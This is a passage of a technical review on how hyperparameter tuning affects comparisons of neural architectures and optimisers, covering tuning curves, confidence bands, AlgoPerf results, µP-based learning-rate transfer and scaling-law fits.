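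At the full budget, the unbiased estimate is the highest observed score, because only one set contains all the trials. For the four scores above, it gives 82, while the 2019 estimate gives 80.5. So in this experiment, comparing the best score from each search, as most leaderboards do, was less reliable than comparing smoothed values. The 2019 estimate is not always safer, since families A and B are a counterexample. With 100 trials the two estimates were nearly the same, so the choice between them matters little in large searches.

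### Confidence bands

With few trials, the result depends more on which trials happen to be sampled than on the choice of estimator. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials per model from the Reuters results. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the perceptron after 20 trials by the 2019 estimate and after 13 by the unbiased one. In the other, the perceptron stayed ahead throughout by both estimates. A researcher with only one of these samples would have seen no sign that the other conclusion was possible.

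The usual way to measure such uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed scores and measures how much the estimate varies across them. It fails for tuning curves because a resampled search cannot contain a score above the highest observed one, although a new search could. When Tang and colleagues built 95% intervals this way from samples of 50 trials, the intervals for the best of 20 trials contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

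Lourie and colleagues instead put limits on F and convert them into limits on the tuning curve. A simple way to get the first limits is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With N trials and a permitted error probability α, the true F lies within a distance ε of the observed share at every score at once, where

ε = √( ln(2/α) / (2N) )

For 48 trials and 80% confidence, α is 0.2 and ε is √(ln 10 / 96), or about 0.155.

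Suppose half of the 48 trials score 85 or less. The true share then lies between 34.5% and 65.5%. Raising both limits to the power k gives limits for the best of k trials. The probability that the best of three trials scores 85 or less therefore lies between 0.345³ and 0.655³, or about 4% and 28%. For each k, the band for the median tuning curve runs between the scores at which the two raised limits reach one half.

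The DKW limits are too loose near the best scores. All 48 observed scores are at or below the highest one, so the lower limit on F at that score is 1 − 0.155, or 84.5%. Up to 15.5% of configurations could therefore beat the highest observed score. If 15.5% did, five new trials would probably include one of them, so beyond four trials the band's only upper limit is the highest score the metric allows.

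The true uncertainty is much smaller at the ends of the distribution than in the middle. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the value of F at the i-th lowest of N scores has a Beta(i, N + 1 − i) distribution. For N = 48, its standard deviation is about 0.07 in the middle and 0.02 at the highest score, but the DKW limits are equally wide everywhere. Lourie and colleagues use limits that Learned-Miller and DeStefano devised in 2008, which give each observed score its own interval with the same chance of error. These limits are narrow at the top, so 48 trials give an informative upper limit for budgets of up to about eight trials.

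Bounding the curve up to k trials at 80% confidence takes about 6.25 × k trials, so comparing two families at a budget of 50 takes over 300 trials of each, far more than most published searches use. For the Reuters samples of 25 trials, even the 50% confidence bands overlapped too much to show which network was better.

Lourie and colleagues recommend the median tuning curve over the mean. Half of all searches do better than the median and half do worse. A rare extreme score can shift the mean a long way, which makes its confidence bands wider. In simulations based on 1,024 real trials of each of two models, the median bands contained the true curve as often as the stated confidence level required.

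The two models were DeBERTa and its successor DeBERTaV3. Both are pretrained transformers, and the team fine-tuned them on another test of whether one sentence follows from another. With 48 trials each, the 80% bands did not overlap. The team tentatively counts evidence as strong when the bands are separate over a substantial part of the curve, fair when each band excludes the other model's estimated curve, and weak when only one band does.

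Lourie and colleagues conclude that DeBERTaV3 is better than DeBERTa at every budget. The confidence bands alone support this only up to about eight trials, because the upper limit of DeBERTa's band is uninformative after that. The two models were also pretrained differently, so the result does not show that DeBERTaV3's architecture is better.

### How fast random search approaches the best score

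To predict the curve beyond the trials already run, researchers need an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, assume that near the best configuration the error rises with the square of the distance from it, as it does near the bottom of any smooth valley. Configurations whose error is within δ of the lowest reachable error then lie within a distance proportional to √δ of the best configuration. If γ independent directions affect the error, the share of the search space they fill is proportional to (√δ) multiplied by itself γ times:

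P(error within δ of the lowest) ∝ δ^(γ/2)

The number γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. It can be smaller than the number the researcher varies, because some hyperparameters hardly matter near the optimum.

After k random trials, the best one has typically landed in a region that fills about 1/k of the search space. Setting δ^(γ/2) proportional to 1/k gives

gap to the lowest reachable error ∝ k^(−2/γ)

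Suppose the gap is one percentage point after 10 trials:

| Trials | Gap if γ = 2 | Gap if γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Shrinking the gap to a tenth takes ten times as many trials when γ = 2 and a hundred times as many when γ = 4.

If the aim is to find the family with the lowest reachable error, the value of γ therefore affects how many trials are needed to rank the families correctly. Suppose family B can reach an error 0.2 points lower than family A can, but B is harder to tune, so after k trials it is further from its lowest reachable error than A is from its own, by 4 × k^(−2/γ) points. B overtakes A after 20 trials if γ is 2, but only after 400 if γ is 4. A team that stopped at 100 trials would report the right order in the first case and the wrong one in the second.

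Seed noise eventually ends this progress. Lourie and colleagues retrained eight ResNet-18 configurations, chosen from across the range of results, 128 times each. For all but the worst configurations, the errors followed a bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points for the good ones. Once the gap is smaller than that, further trials mostly find lucky seeds. In the table above, this happens after about 80 trials if γ is 2 and about 700 if γ is 4.

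The team tested the theory with 1,024 random configurations in each of three settings: training a language model with 33 million weights, fine-tuning DeBERTaV3, and training ResNet-18 on ImageNet. In all three, the predicted curve stayed inside the 95% band around the observed one. The theory describes only configurations close enough to the best, but these made up 44%, 57% and 34% of the results respectively, so the formula applied from the first or second trial onwards.

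In a harder test, they picked 48 of the 1,024 trials in each setting, fitted the formula to those, and compared its prediction with the full set. The bands that assume nothing about the distribution had no upper limit after eight trials, while the fitted bands gave useful limits beyond 48. The fitted bands contained the true curve whenever the other bands did. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because it rests on one sample per setting and the team judged by eye where the formula begins to apply.

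### Does architecture change the effective number of hyperparameters?

In these experiments, γ depended more on the search space than on the architecture. Lourie and colleagues tuned three convolutional networks from different periods, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt Tiny, in one search space with seven hyperparameters, using about 500 trials each. They estimated γ to be 2 for all three networks, and 1 for both DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3, which shared a search space with five hyperparameters.

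If two families have the same γ and noise is negligible, their tuning curves can cross at most once in the range where the formula holds, because the difference between the curves is a constant plus a single shrinking term. Once the ranking has changed, more trials in that range would not change it back.

Model size seems to affect γ. In the 2026 study of small language models, Lourie and colleagues found that γ fell towards 1 as the number of weights grew, which helps explain why larger models were easier to tune. They also tested how many configurations per model size are needed to reveal the scaling law, the smooth fall in error as models grow. They saw no pattern with 4 configurations per size, and with 16 the results were too noisy to estimate the law. A pattern appeared with 64, but only 256 gave an accurate curve. The models used for fitting had 4 to 34 million weights, so researchers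 who compare architectures at that size with a dozen trials each could easily mistake tuning noise for a difference in how well the architectures scale.

### How many trials until the ranking settles?

As more configurations are tried, the models' best scores can level off before their ranking stabilizes. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods that learn to control robots or play games from recorded examples. Some differ in architecture and others in training procedure. The team ran about 200 trials of nearly every method on each dataset it was tested on, then checked how well smaller searches reproduced the full search's results.

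On continuous control tasks, such as moving a robot arm, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the methods took longer to approach its final order. On Atari games, the ranking largely settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. A ranking can still change after the best scores have nearly levelled off, because small late improvements can reorder methods with similar scores.

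The true ranking may take more configurations to settle than these figures suggest. Each smaller search was a subset of the full search used as the reference, so the two had to agree more as the smaller one grew.

Omi and colleagues also found that scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of method-dataset combinations, and in 83% after they removed outliers. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. A team with few trials therefore learns more from new configurations than from new seeds, but once it has found several good configurations, it needs repeated seeds to tell them apart.

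### Independent trials and the search space

The formula F(y)ᵏ holds only if the trials are independent draws from one distribution, so neither the estimators nor the bands apply to Bayesian optimisation or manual search. For example, Omi and colleagues used an adaptive method for part of their search, so their curves describe that search and not random search in general.

Lourie and colleagues suggest using random search to compare models and a more efficient method to tune the model that will be deployed. Researchers can still save computation by stopping poor trials early, provided they fix the stopping thresholds in advance. When γ is large, random search becomes impractical and researchers need another way to measure how hard a model is to tune.

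Deleting poor configurations from a search space raises the tuning curve, just as it raises the distribution curve. If a researcher removes the worse half of family B's configurations, so that its scores are spread evenly from 72 to 84, its expected best score after k trials becomes 72 + 12k/(k + 1), and B catches up with A after three trials instead of nine. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that different search spaces could have changed their SciTail curves, and that researchers often know better ranges for popular models than for new ones.

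A search space can also be too narrow for one of the families. In the experiment with three convolutional networks, ConvNeXt Tiny reached 74.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.1% in its original publication. The shared search space, designed for ResNet-18, did not allow enough training for the larger network. ConvNeXt Tiny's tuning curve still fitted the theory well and would level off near 75%, so a good fit does not show that the search space contains the family's best configurations.

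As a search grows, the validation scores in a tuning curve can only rise, but scores on new data can fall. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) reports such a fall for random searches on tabular data. The average score on new data, measured relative to a smaller search, peaked at 0.50 to 0.53 with 500 to 750 configurations and fell to 0.49 to 0.51 with 4,000, because the larger searches overfitted the validation data. The drop is small and begins at budgets well above those of most architecture comparisons.

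## What makes a tuning comparison fair?

Researchers can use at least six rules to tune the architecture families they compare. Each rule keeps something equal across the families, but comparisons made under different rules answer different questions and can rank different families first.

| Rule | Question it answers | Family it may favour |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration for all | Which family does best with these exact settings? | The one the settings came from |
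| One grid for all | Which family does best within this list of settings? | One that tolerates many settings, or whose good settings lie on the grid |
| Equal trials | Which family does best after this many attempts? | One with few hyperparameters, a well-chosen search space or slow, expensive trials |
| Equal computing time | Which family does best for this much computing? | One that trains quickly or has efficient code |
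| Tuning until the score stops improving | Which family can reach the best score? | One that is hard to tune but excellent at its best |
| Default settings | Which family does best if the user tunes nothing? | One whose developers put the most work into the defaults |

### One configuration or one list of configurations

*When do complex-valued neural networks help?* (Kumar, 2026) shows how much the first two rules can differ. Kumar compared networks that calculate with complex numbers with ordinary, real-valued ones on telling apart three ways of encoding data in a radio signal's phase. A complex number can hold both the strength and the phase of a wave, so complex networks seem a natural choice for radio. Kumar ran 16 trials from one search space, with six seeds each, for a complex network and three real ones. One real network had about as many weights as the complex network, and another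 needed about as much compute.

Kumar then applied two selection rules to the same trials. The first rule uses the complex network's best configuration, as measured by validation score, for every network. The second uses each network's own best configuration.

| Selection rule | Complex network | Best real network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complex network's best configuration for all | 72.93% | 49.99% | 22.94 points |
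| Each network's own best configuration | 72.93% | 70.47% | 2.46 points |

Almost nine tenths of the gap under the first rule comes from giving the real networks a configuration that suits them badly, with a learning rate of 0.024. In some runs, the first weight update was so large that the real network gave all three classes the same probability and never recovered. In a follow-up on synthetic signals, four of nine runs failed this way at that learning rate, and none did when Kumar divided it by ten and changed nothing else.

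The first rule also made the real networks' scores depend on the complex network's activation function (the non-linear step in each layer). Kumar tried five activation functions in the complex network and left the real networks' design unchanged. With three of them, the complex network did best at a learning rate of 0.024 or more and led by about 23 points. With the other two, it did best at 0.008 or less, winning by 2.9 points with one and losing by 2.6 with the other. The best real network scored anywhere from 47% to 70%.

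Kumar considers the shared configuration a legitimate test of robustness, but a single configuration is weak evidence, especially when one of the competitors picks it. A better measure would be the share of all 16 configurations with which each network trains properly. The 2.46-point gap is a fairer estimate of the difference between tuned networks, though only for small networks and three of the benchmark's 24 signal types.

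Researchers who train thousands of architectures often use one configuration for all of them, because tuning each would take too much compute. Testing every architecture with the same list of configurations is fairer, but the list can still suit one family better than another. For example, Mamba trains well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and earlier researchers had tried values above and below that range but none inside it.

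### Equal trials

Researchers who compare optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, have argued in more detail about the rules for a fair comparison. The simplest common optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), applies one learning rate to every weight. Adam, the most popular alternative, also scales the step for each weight separately. Inventors of new optimisers regularly report that theirs beats Adam, and the result depends heavily on how well they tuned each optimiser.

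*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* introduced AlgoPerf, a contest to settle such claims. It measures how long each optimiser takes to reach a fixed score on each of eight tasks, using the same networks and hardware. Each team submits an optimiser and one search space for all the tasks. Under the 2023 rules, the organisers draw 20 configurations for each task and keep the one that reaches the target fastest. They repeat this search five times and take the median of the fastest training times, which estimates what a typical user could expect.

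The teams supply their own search spaces because the organisers regard tuning as part of the method. The organisers tested this view by tuning AdamW, a version of Adam, with two search spaces, one inside the other. With 20 trials, the narrower space gave better results on all eight tasks. On ImageNet, for example, ResNet-50's median error was 23.3% with the narrow space and 24.3% with the broad one. With unlimited trials, the broad space could do no worse, since it contains every configuration in the narrow one. A researcher who gave a new optimiser a narrow space and AdamW the broad one could therefore report a one-point gain for an optimiser that was no better than AdamW.

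Dodge and colleagues concede that giving each model the same number of trials does not make a comparison fair when the search spaces differ. Logistic regression and the convolutional network in their sentiment experiment have different hyperparameters, so they could not share a search space. Researchers have also spent years narrowing the ranges for popular models, and nobody can convert that experience into a number of trials.

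The number of trials matters most for methods that rarely work. Suppose an optimiser reaches the target with one random configuration in ten. A search of n trials then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 88% for 20 trials and 41% for five. The median time to target over five searches is finite only if at least three succeed, which happens about 99% of the time with 20 trials per search but only 33% of the time with five.

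The organisers of the first competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams, reduced the budget to five trials per search. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that scoring the entries still took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors. Distributed Shampoo, which accounts for how the weights within a layer interact, won the contest that allowed tuning and trained about 28% faster than the baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW won a separate contest in which entrants could not tune. The organisers also scored it under the tuning contest's rules, where it would have come eighth.

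On ResNet-50, three entries, including Distributed Shampoo, reached the target in at least one of the five repeated searches but in fewer than three, and only one optimiser reached it reliably. With a single search per entry, which of those three passed would have depended on luck.

### Equal computing time

Allowing every model family the same number of trials gives slow families more computing time. In the sentiment experiment, the convolutional network got about 25 times as much computing time as logistic regression for the same number of trials. Allowing every family the same computing time removes this advantage, but the results then also depend on how well each family's code is written.

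Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, measured how implementation affects AlgoPerf scores, which run from 0 to 1. With the same hyperparameters, Muon, a newer optimiser that does extra matrix calculations at every step, scored 0.383 when every processor repeated those calculations and 0.423 when the processors divided them up. Changing the hyperparameters had a larger effect, lowering the faster version's score to 0.314. Schedule-Free AdamW came first among the 13 entries when it ran in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, but its version for JAX, another library, finished outside the top three.

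Someone who will use the same code and hardware should compare families by time. Time is less suitable for judging a new architecture's potential, because engineers have had years to speed up convolution and attention. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) counts trials instead, because the formula for a tuning curve requires independent trials. The researchers then checked that their conclusions also held when they measured time.

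Researchers also need to tune every method for the same goal. The AlgoPerf team tuned AdamW twice on ResNet-50, once for runs of 186,666 steps and once for runs of 233,333. The median errors were 22.7% and 22.6%, a difference that is hard to distinguish from variation between seeds. A team that wants the lowest error will choose the longer run to be safe. If another team then tunes a new optimiser to reach 22.7% as quickly as possible, and compares it with AdamW's time from the longer run, AdamW will appear to need about 25% more time than it does.

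The choice of target can also change the winner. In the 2026 results, Muon rose from sixth place to first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made all the targets 12% easier. An entry gets no credit for narrowly missing a target, and Muon had come close on many tasks.

### Does the cost of tuning count?

Teja S and colleagues argue that a fair comparison must include the effort of finding good hyperparameters. Ease of tuning alone is not enough, because an optimiser that gives the same poor result with every setting needs no tuning but is still useless. To account for both tuning effort and performance, they define an optimiser as an update rule plus a probability distribution for sampling its hyperparameters, and compare the best result expected after each number of random trials.

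Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most reliable choice at every tuning budget across nine tasks. The SGD variants were about 20% behind it at small budgets and 10% behind at large ones. Tuning all four of Adam's hyperparameters gave worse results than tuning only the learning rate at small budgets, but came within 2–3% of it at large ones.

Choi and colleagues had taken the opposite view in another 2019 study, comparing optimisers by the best results they can reach. They argued that an optimiser which includes another as a special case should never do worse, given enough tuning. Adam with four free hyperparameters includes Adam with one, so its best configuration is at least as good. This is consistent with the results on the nine tasks, where the version with one hyperparameter did better only because random search finds its good configurations sooner. The two studies disagree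 about whether a comparison should take into account the search needed to find good configurations.

Each side also did tuning that its comparison leaves out. Teja S and colleagues object that Choi and colleagues chose a search space by hand for each problem, which requires knowing in advance what works. But Teja S and colleagues derived their own hyperparameter distributions from preliminary searches on a standard set of tasks, keeping the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and then used the same tasks in the comparison. They didn't count these searches because others can reuse the distributions.

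The same choice arises with architectures. A company that tunes a model once and runs it for years can almost ignore the effort of tuning, but a hospital that must fit a new network to each type of scan has to take it into account.

Researchers who want to compare the best reachable scores usually tune until the score stops improving, as the DeepMind team did with the LSTM and its rivals. With random search, it is hard to know when to stop. If a researcher has run n trials and runs k more, the best of all n + k is equally likely to be any of them, so

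P(no improvement in k more trials) = n / (n + k)

After 100 trials of random search, another 50 will bring no improvement two times in three, no matter how far the best score so far is from the best possible score. Fifty trials without improvement are therefore poor evidence that the search has finished. These odds do not apply to adaptive search, but it can also get stuck in one region while a better one remains untested.

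### Default settings

A comparison of default settings measures what a user gets without tuning. To measure how much comparing at default settings affects results for optimisers, Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on nine AlgoPerf tasks in 2026. They scored each run by dividing the task's time limit by the time the run took to reach the target, then averaged the scores over the tasks, so a higher score means faster training.

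| Optimiser | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task | Configurations scoring 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 70% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 71% |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 1% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 85% |

When each optimiser must use one configuration for every task, NAdamW, a relative of AdamW, narrowly leads. When the researcher tunes each task separately, Muon leads by a wide margin and AdEMAMix passes DiLoCo. With five or fewer random trials, DiLoCo has the highest expected score because almost none of its configurations fail. The same runs therefore give three different winners under three reasonable tuning rules. The exact scores are less certain than this pattern because Kasimbeg and colleagues estimated the finishing times of some runs that had missed the target.

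Muon's score drops by more than half when it must use one configuration for all tasks, while NAdamW's drops by about a third. The 2023 paper found a similar drop for NAdamW and three other optimisers. For each of the four, every configuration was at least 16.9% worse on some task than the best configuration for that task.

An architecture's default settings already reflect its developers' tuning, so comparing architectures at their defaults does not remove the effect of tuning. In its contest without tuning, AlgoPerf allows entrants to run a large search beforehand to find their single configuration, on the grounds that it must then work on every task. Developers of architectures can do the same, so a comparison at defaults may favour the family whose developers had the most computing time. An architecture whose defaults were tuned on large photographs may also do badly on small medical scans,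 even though it would do well there after tuning.

A configuration can turn off the feature being tested. An AdEMAMix entry placed second in the 2026 contest. AdEMAMix adds a long-term memory of past updates to AdamW, but this entry phased in the memory over 500,000 steps, and the longest task lasted about 113,000, so it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry, which did use the memory, placed twelfth out of 13.

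### Unequal budgets

Many published comparisons follow none of these rules, and the families received different amounts of tuning. Dodge and colleagues propose a way to interpret such comparisons. If the family with the smaller budget wins, the result stands, because more tuning would not have made it lose. If the family with the larger budget wins, the family, the budget or both may explain the win. For example, the LSTM received about 1,500 trials on Penn Treebank. If a new model beat it with fewer trials, that would be evidence that the new model is better, but a loss could be due to the new model's smaller budget.

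By this rule, GraphPFN's win over classic graph networks stands, since GraphPFN had ten trials per dataset and the classic networks had 800 in total. The wins of enhanced message-passing networks over graph transformers are ambiguous, because nobody knows how many trials each side had.

The rule depends on assumptions that Dodge and colleagues do not spell out. It assumes that more trials cannot lower the best score. This holds for the validation score when a researcher extends an existing search, but the test score can fall if the extra trials overfit the validation data. The rule also assumes that the winning margin is larger than the variation between seeds.

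The reported tuning budget also has to include unrecorded trials during development and the work of narrowing the search space. Otherwise, an architecture family that wins with the smaller reported budget may actually have had more tuning, which could explain its win.

Even a valid win holds only up to the loser's tuning budget. In the earlier example, scores are spread evenly from 78 to 82 for family A and from 60 to 84 for family B. A's expected best score after five trials is 81.3, which beats B's 81.0 after seven. A would still win if it also had seven trials, but after 20 trials each, B leads by 82.9 to 81.8. The rule therefore establishes that more tuning of A would not reverse the result, but more tuning of B still might.

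### The person who tunes

Giving people the same amount of time to tune by hand does not ensure that they tune equally well. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to tune the same image network on the same data, with the same hardware and random seed. Each person had up to two hours and could change 15 hyperparameters. The team then trained each person's final configuration ten times and measured its accuracy on test images.

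People with more experience in deep learning generally reached higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.60) and needed fewer attempts. Most of those with some experience started from the default values for the optional hyperparameters and changed them step by step, while beginners more often guessed. Everyone who started from the defaults finished above 50% accuracy, compared with an average of 42% for 320 random configurations. Even among the 11 people with more than nine months of experience, final accuracy differed by as much as five percentage points.

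The participants tried 463 configurations, about 15 each. A paper that reported only "15 manual trials" would leave out much of what determined the result. The study covers one network and one dataset, and experienced people may differ from beginners in other ways, such as programming skill. But the team hid the names of the network and dataset, so participants could use only general knowledge. The inventor of an architecture also knows it in detail, and probably has a larger advantage when tuning it than these experts had.

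Anand and colleagues recommend tuning the baseline with as much effort as the new model, but nobody has a good unit for measuring effort. Automatic search removes differences in how people react to each result, but a person still chooses the search space. One remedy is to let experts on each architecture family choose its search space, as AlgoPerf does with optimisers, and have someone else run the trials.

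### Equal treatment on the test set

A flawed tuning procedure can preserve the ranking of architectures if it is applied equally to all of them. In the experiment with 36,000 networks described earlier, Fregonara and colleagues chose hyperparameters by test score, which inflates the results, but the ranking of the architectures barely changed. The top architecture stayed the same on all five benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy of the four best networks on the paraphrase task.

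| Network | Tuned on validation data | Tuned on test data |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, small | 86.23 | 87.22 |
| RoBERTa | 85.96 | 87.13 |
| XLNet | 84.78 | 85.83 |
| ALBERT | 84.30 | 85.65 |

When researchers tune both of the top two networks on test data, most of the gain cancels out. DeBERTaV3's lead over RoBERTa shrinks from 0.27 points to 0.09.

If only RoBERTa's developers tune on the test data, the other networks get no matching gain. RoBERTa then scores 87.13 against DeBERTaV3's 86.23 and takes first place by 0.90 points. The experiment included eight networks on this task, and five of the seven below first place would each move up at least one place if that network alone were tuned on the test data. These gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, but a leaderboard that lists single scores would still show the new order.

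The reassuring result therefore applies only when everyone breaks the rule in the same way. It also comes from random search, and Fregonara and colleagues warn that people or programs that learn from each test score might gain more. It does not justify tuning one family more than another, on test or validation data. The researchers ask authors to report test tuning so that readers can tell whether two scores are comparable.

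## How can architectures be compared when training is too expensive to repeat?

Most of these rules require researchers to train each family many times, which developers of large language models cannot afford. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimates that training one model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 40,000 GPU-hours and costs roughly $100,000. At that price, the 300 trials used to compute a confidence band for a budget of 50 trials would cost $30 million per family. Even the 48 trials from which Lourie and colleagues extrapolated would cost almost $5 million. Researchers instead predict good settings from theory, extrapolate from small models, or tune thoroughly at a moderate size.

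### Predicting settings from a narrower network

The best learning rate for a narrow network is usually wrong for a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), widening a plain feed-forward network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer shifted its best learning rate by about a factor of ten.

A very small network shows why. It multiplies its input x by n weights u₁ to uₙ, multiplies each result by a second weight v, and adds them up:

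f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ) × x

Common practice gives each u a starting variance of 1 and each v a starting variance of 1/n. A training step with learning rate 1 adds θuᵢ to vᵢ and θvᵢ to uᵢ, where θ depends on the error. The new output contains the term

θ × (u₁² + … + uₙ²) × x ≈ θ × n × x

so the same step changes the output 32 times as much at width 8,192 as at width 256.

The maximal update parametrisation, or µP, scales each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that a step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width. In the example, it gives each v a variance of 1/n² and uses learning rates of θ/n for v and θn for u. The term above becomes (θ/n) × n = θ, and the matching term in v² becomes θn × n × 1/n² = θ, so neither depends on n. The researcher then tunes θ, the one multiplier that all layers share, and its best value hardly changes as the network gets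 wider.

Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would not have the same effect. A transformer's word embeddings change by the same amount per step at every width, so a rate low enough for the other layers would leave the embeddings almost untrained. For the optimiser Adam, µP therefore treats each type of weight differently:

| Weights | Starting variance, usual | Starting variance, µP | Learning rate, µP |
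|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Independent of width | Independent of width | Independent of width |
| Hidden | 1/width | 1/width | Proportional to 1/width |
| Output | 1/width | 1/width² | Proportional to 1/width |

In µTransfer, researchers tune a small µP network and copy its settings to the large one. On a German–English translation task, 64 random trials at a quarter of the width used as much compute as five at full width. *Tensor Programs V* repeated both searches 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with µTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The lower quartiles were further apart, at 35.27 and 33.62, so most of the benefit came from avoiding bad searches. When the team copied settings without µP, training diverged.

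The team also tuned a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 by searching for settings on a copy with 40 million weights, which took 7% as much compute as the final run. The tuned model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.) The rerun used lower numerical precision and, by mistake, a different form of attention, so tuning may not account for the whole gap.

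Dropout and weight decay do not transfer, because the best amount of regularisation also depends on dataset size. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) adds that µTransfer helps mainly early in training and that longer runs need adjustments to weight decay.

### New architectures need their own derivation

µTransfer makes a comparison fair only if the scaling rule suits both architectures. The theory behind µP covers a limited set of operations, so researchers have derived separate versions for networks with most weights removed, in *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024), and for networks that process data as waves, in *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025).

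A rule derived from theory can still fail in practice. Three operations in Mamba fall outside the theory behind µP, and an earlier team had derived a special rule for state-space layers. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with the original µP on seven networks built from transformer blocks, Mamba blocks or both. With the original µP, the best learning rate on the grid was the same at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024 for all seven networks. With the special rule, it changed with width for all six networks that contained Mamba. The special rule assumes that Mamba's memory grows with the network's width, but the standard code keeps it fixed.

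Every version of µP also failed the usual check on the mixed networks, which tests whether the numbers inside a network stay the same size as it widens. Researchers with a new architecture therefore need to try several learning rates at several widths before they trust a scaling rule. Seo and colleagues spaced their rates about a factor of three apart and ran most of these tests for only 2,000 steps, so they could have missed a smaller drift in the best learning rate.

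Without µP, the best learning rate fell tenfold from the narrowest to the widest pure transformer, but only threefold for four of the mixed networks. A team that tuned the transformer and one of those four at width 256, then copied the settings to width 1,024, would put the transformer at a disadvantage.

### One recipe for 15,625 networks

NAS-Bench-201 is a database of 15,625 small image networks, which its developers trained with a single recipe so that others could compare search algorithms cheaply. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Architecture-Aware Scaling of Hyperparameters*, replaced that recipe with settings that depend on each network's structure. In these networks, information can take several paths from input to output. If path p passes through Lₚ non-linear steps and the filters are q pixels wide, their rule is

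learning rate ∝ 1 / ( q × √(L₁³ + L₂³ + …) )

A single path with four steps gets an eighth of the learning rate of a path with one step. Layers that receive more connections also start with smaller weights.

Chen and colleagues retrained a random sample of the networks, changing only the learning rates and starting weights. Average accuracy rose by 0.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.24 on CIFAR-100 and 2.09 on a reduced version of ImageNet. The ranking changed considerably, most among the best networks, and the gaps in accuracy narrowed. Some of the original differences must therefore have come from how well the shared recipe suited each network.

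To check whether chance explained the reshuffling, Chen and colleagues compared the database's results for three seeds on CIFAR-100. Rankings from different seeds agreed more closely with each other than the old ranking did with the new one. But this check measures seed noise only under the old recipe. The same noise can reorder more networks once the gaps between them narrow, so chance may still explain part of the reshuffling.

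The new settings are also predictions, not the result of tuning each network. In a separate test on convolutional networks, the predicted learning rates correlated at 0.86 with the best rates from a grid search. The derivation considers only the first training step and leaves out normalisation layers, which the networks in NAS-Bench-201 contain. The experiment is good evidence against the old ranking of the top networks but does not establish a definitive new one.

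### Extrapolating from small models

Researchers can also train small models of each family at several sizes and fit a scaling law that relates the loss L to the training compute C:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the loss that no model can get below on that text. The excess loss, L − E, forms a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, and α sets its slope. If two families have different slopes, their lines cross somewhere. Suppose family B's excess loss is 5% higher than family A's at the largest size tested, but α is 0.07 for B and 0.05 for A. B catches up once compute has grown by a factor of 1.05^(1/0.02), or about 11. If B's α is 0.06 instead, the factor is about 130.

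Small tuning errors can greatly distort estimates of compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in the estimated compute.

A setting that suits only some model sizes also changes the slope of the fitted line. Suppose families A and B are identical, with α = 0.05, and a team trains them with between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The team tunes B at the largest size and uses the same learning rate at the smallest, which raises B's excess loss there by 5%. A line through B's two end points has a slope of about 0.061. Extended to 10²² operations, it puts B's excess loss 9% below A's, and A appears to need seven times the compute to match B.

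Training details can change the slope of a fit this much, as two conflicting estimates for transformers show. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size for a given amount of compute, C, grows as C^0.88. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that it grows as C^0.5. With 100 times the compute, the best model would be about 58 times larger under the 2020 estimate and ten times larger under the 2022 estimate.

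Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to find the causes. They started from a set-up close to Kaplan's and corrected it step by step on two datasets:

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
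| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

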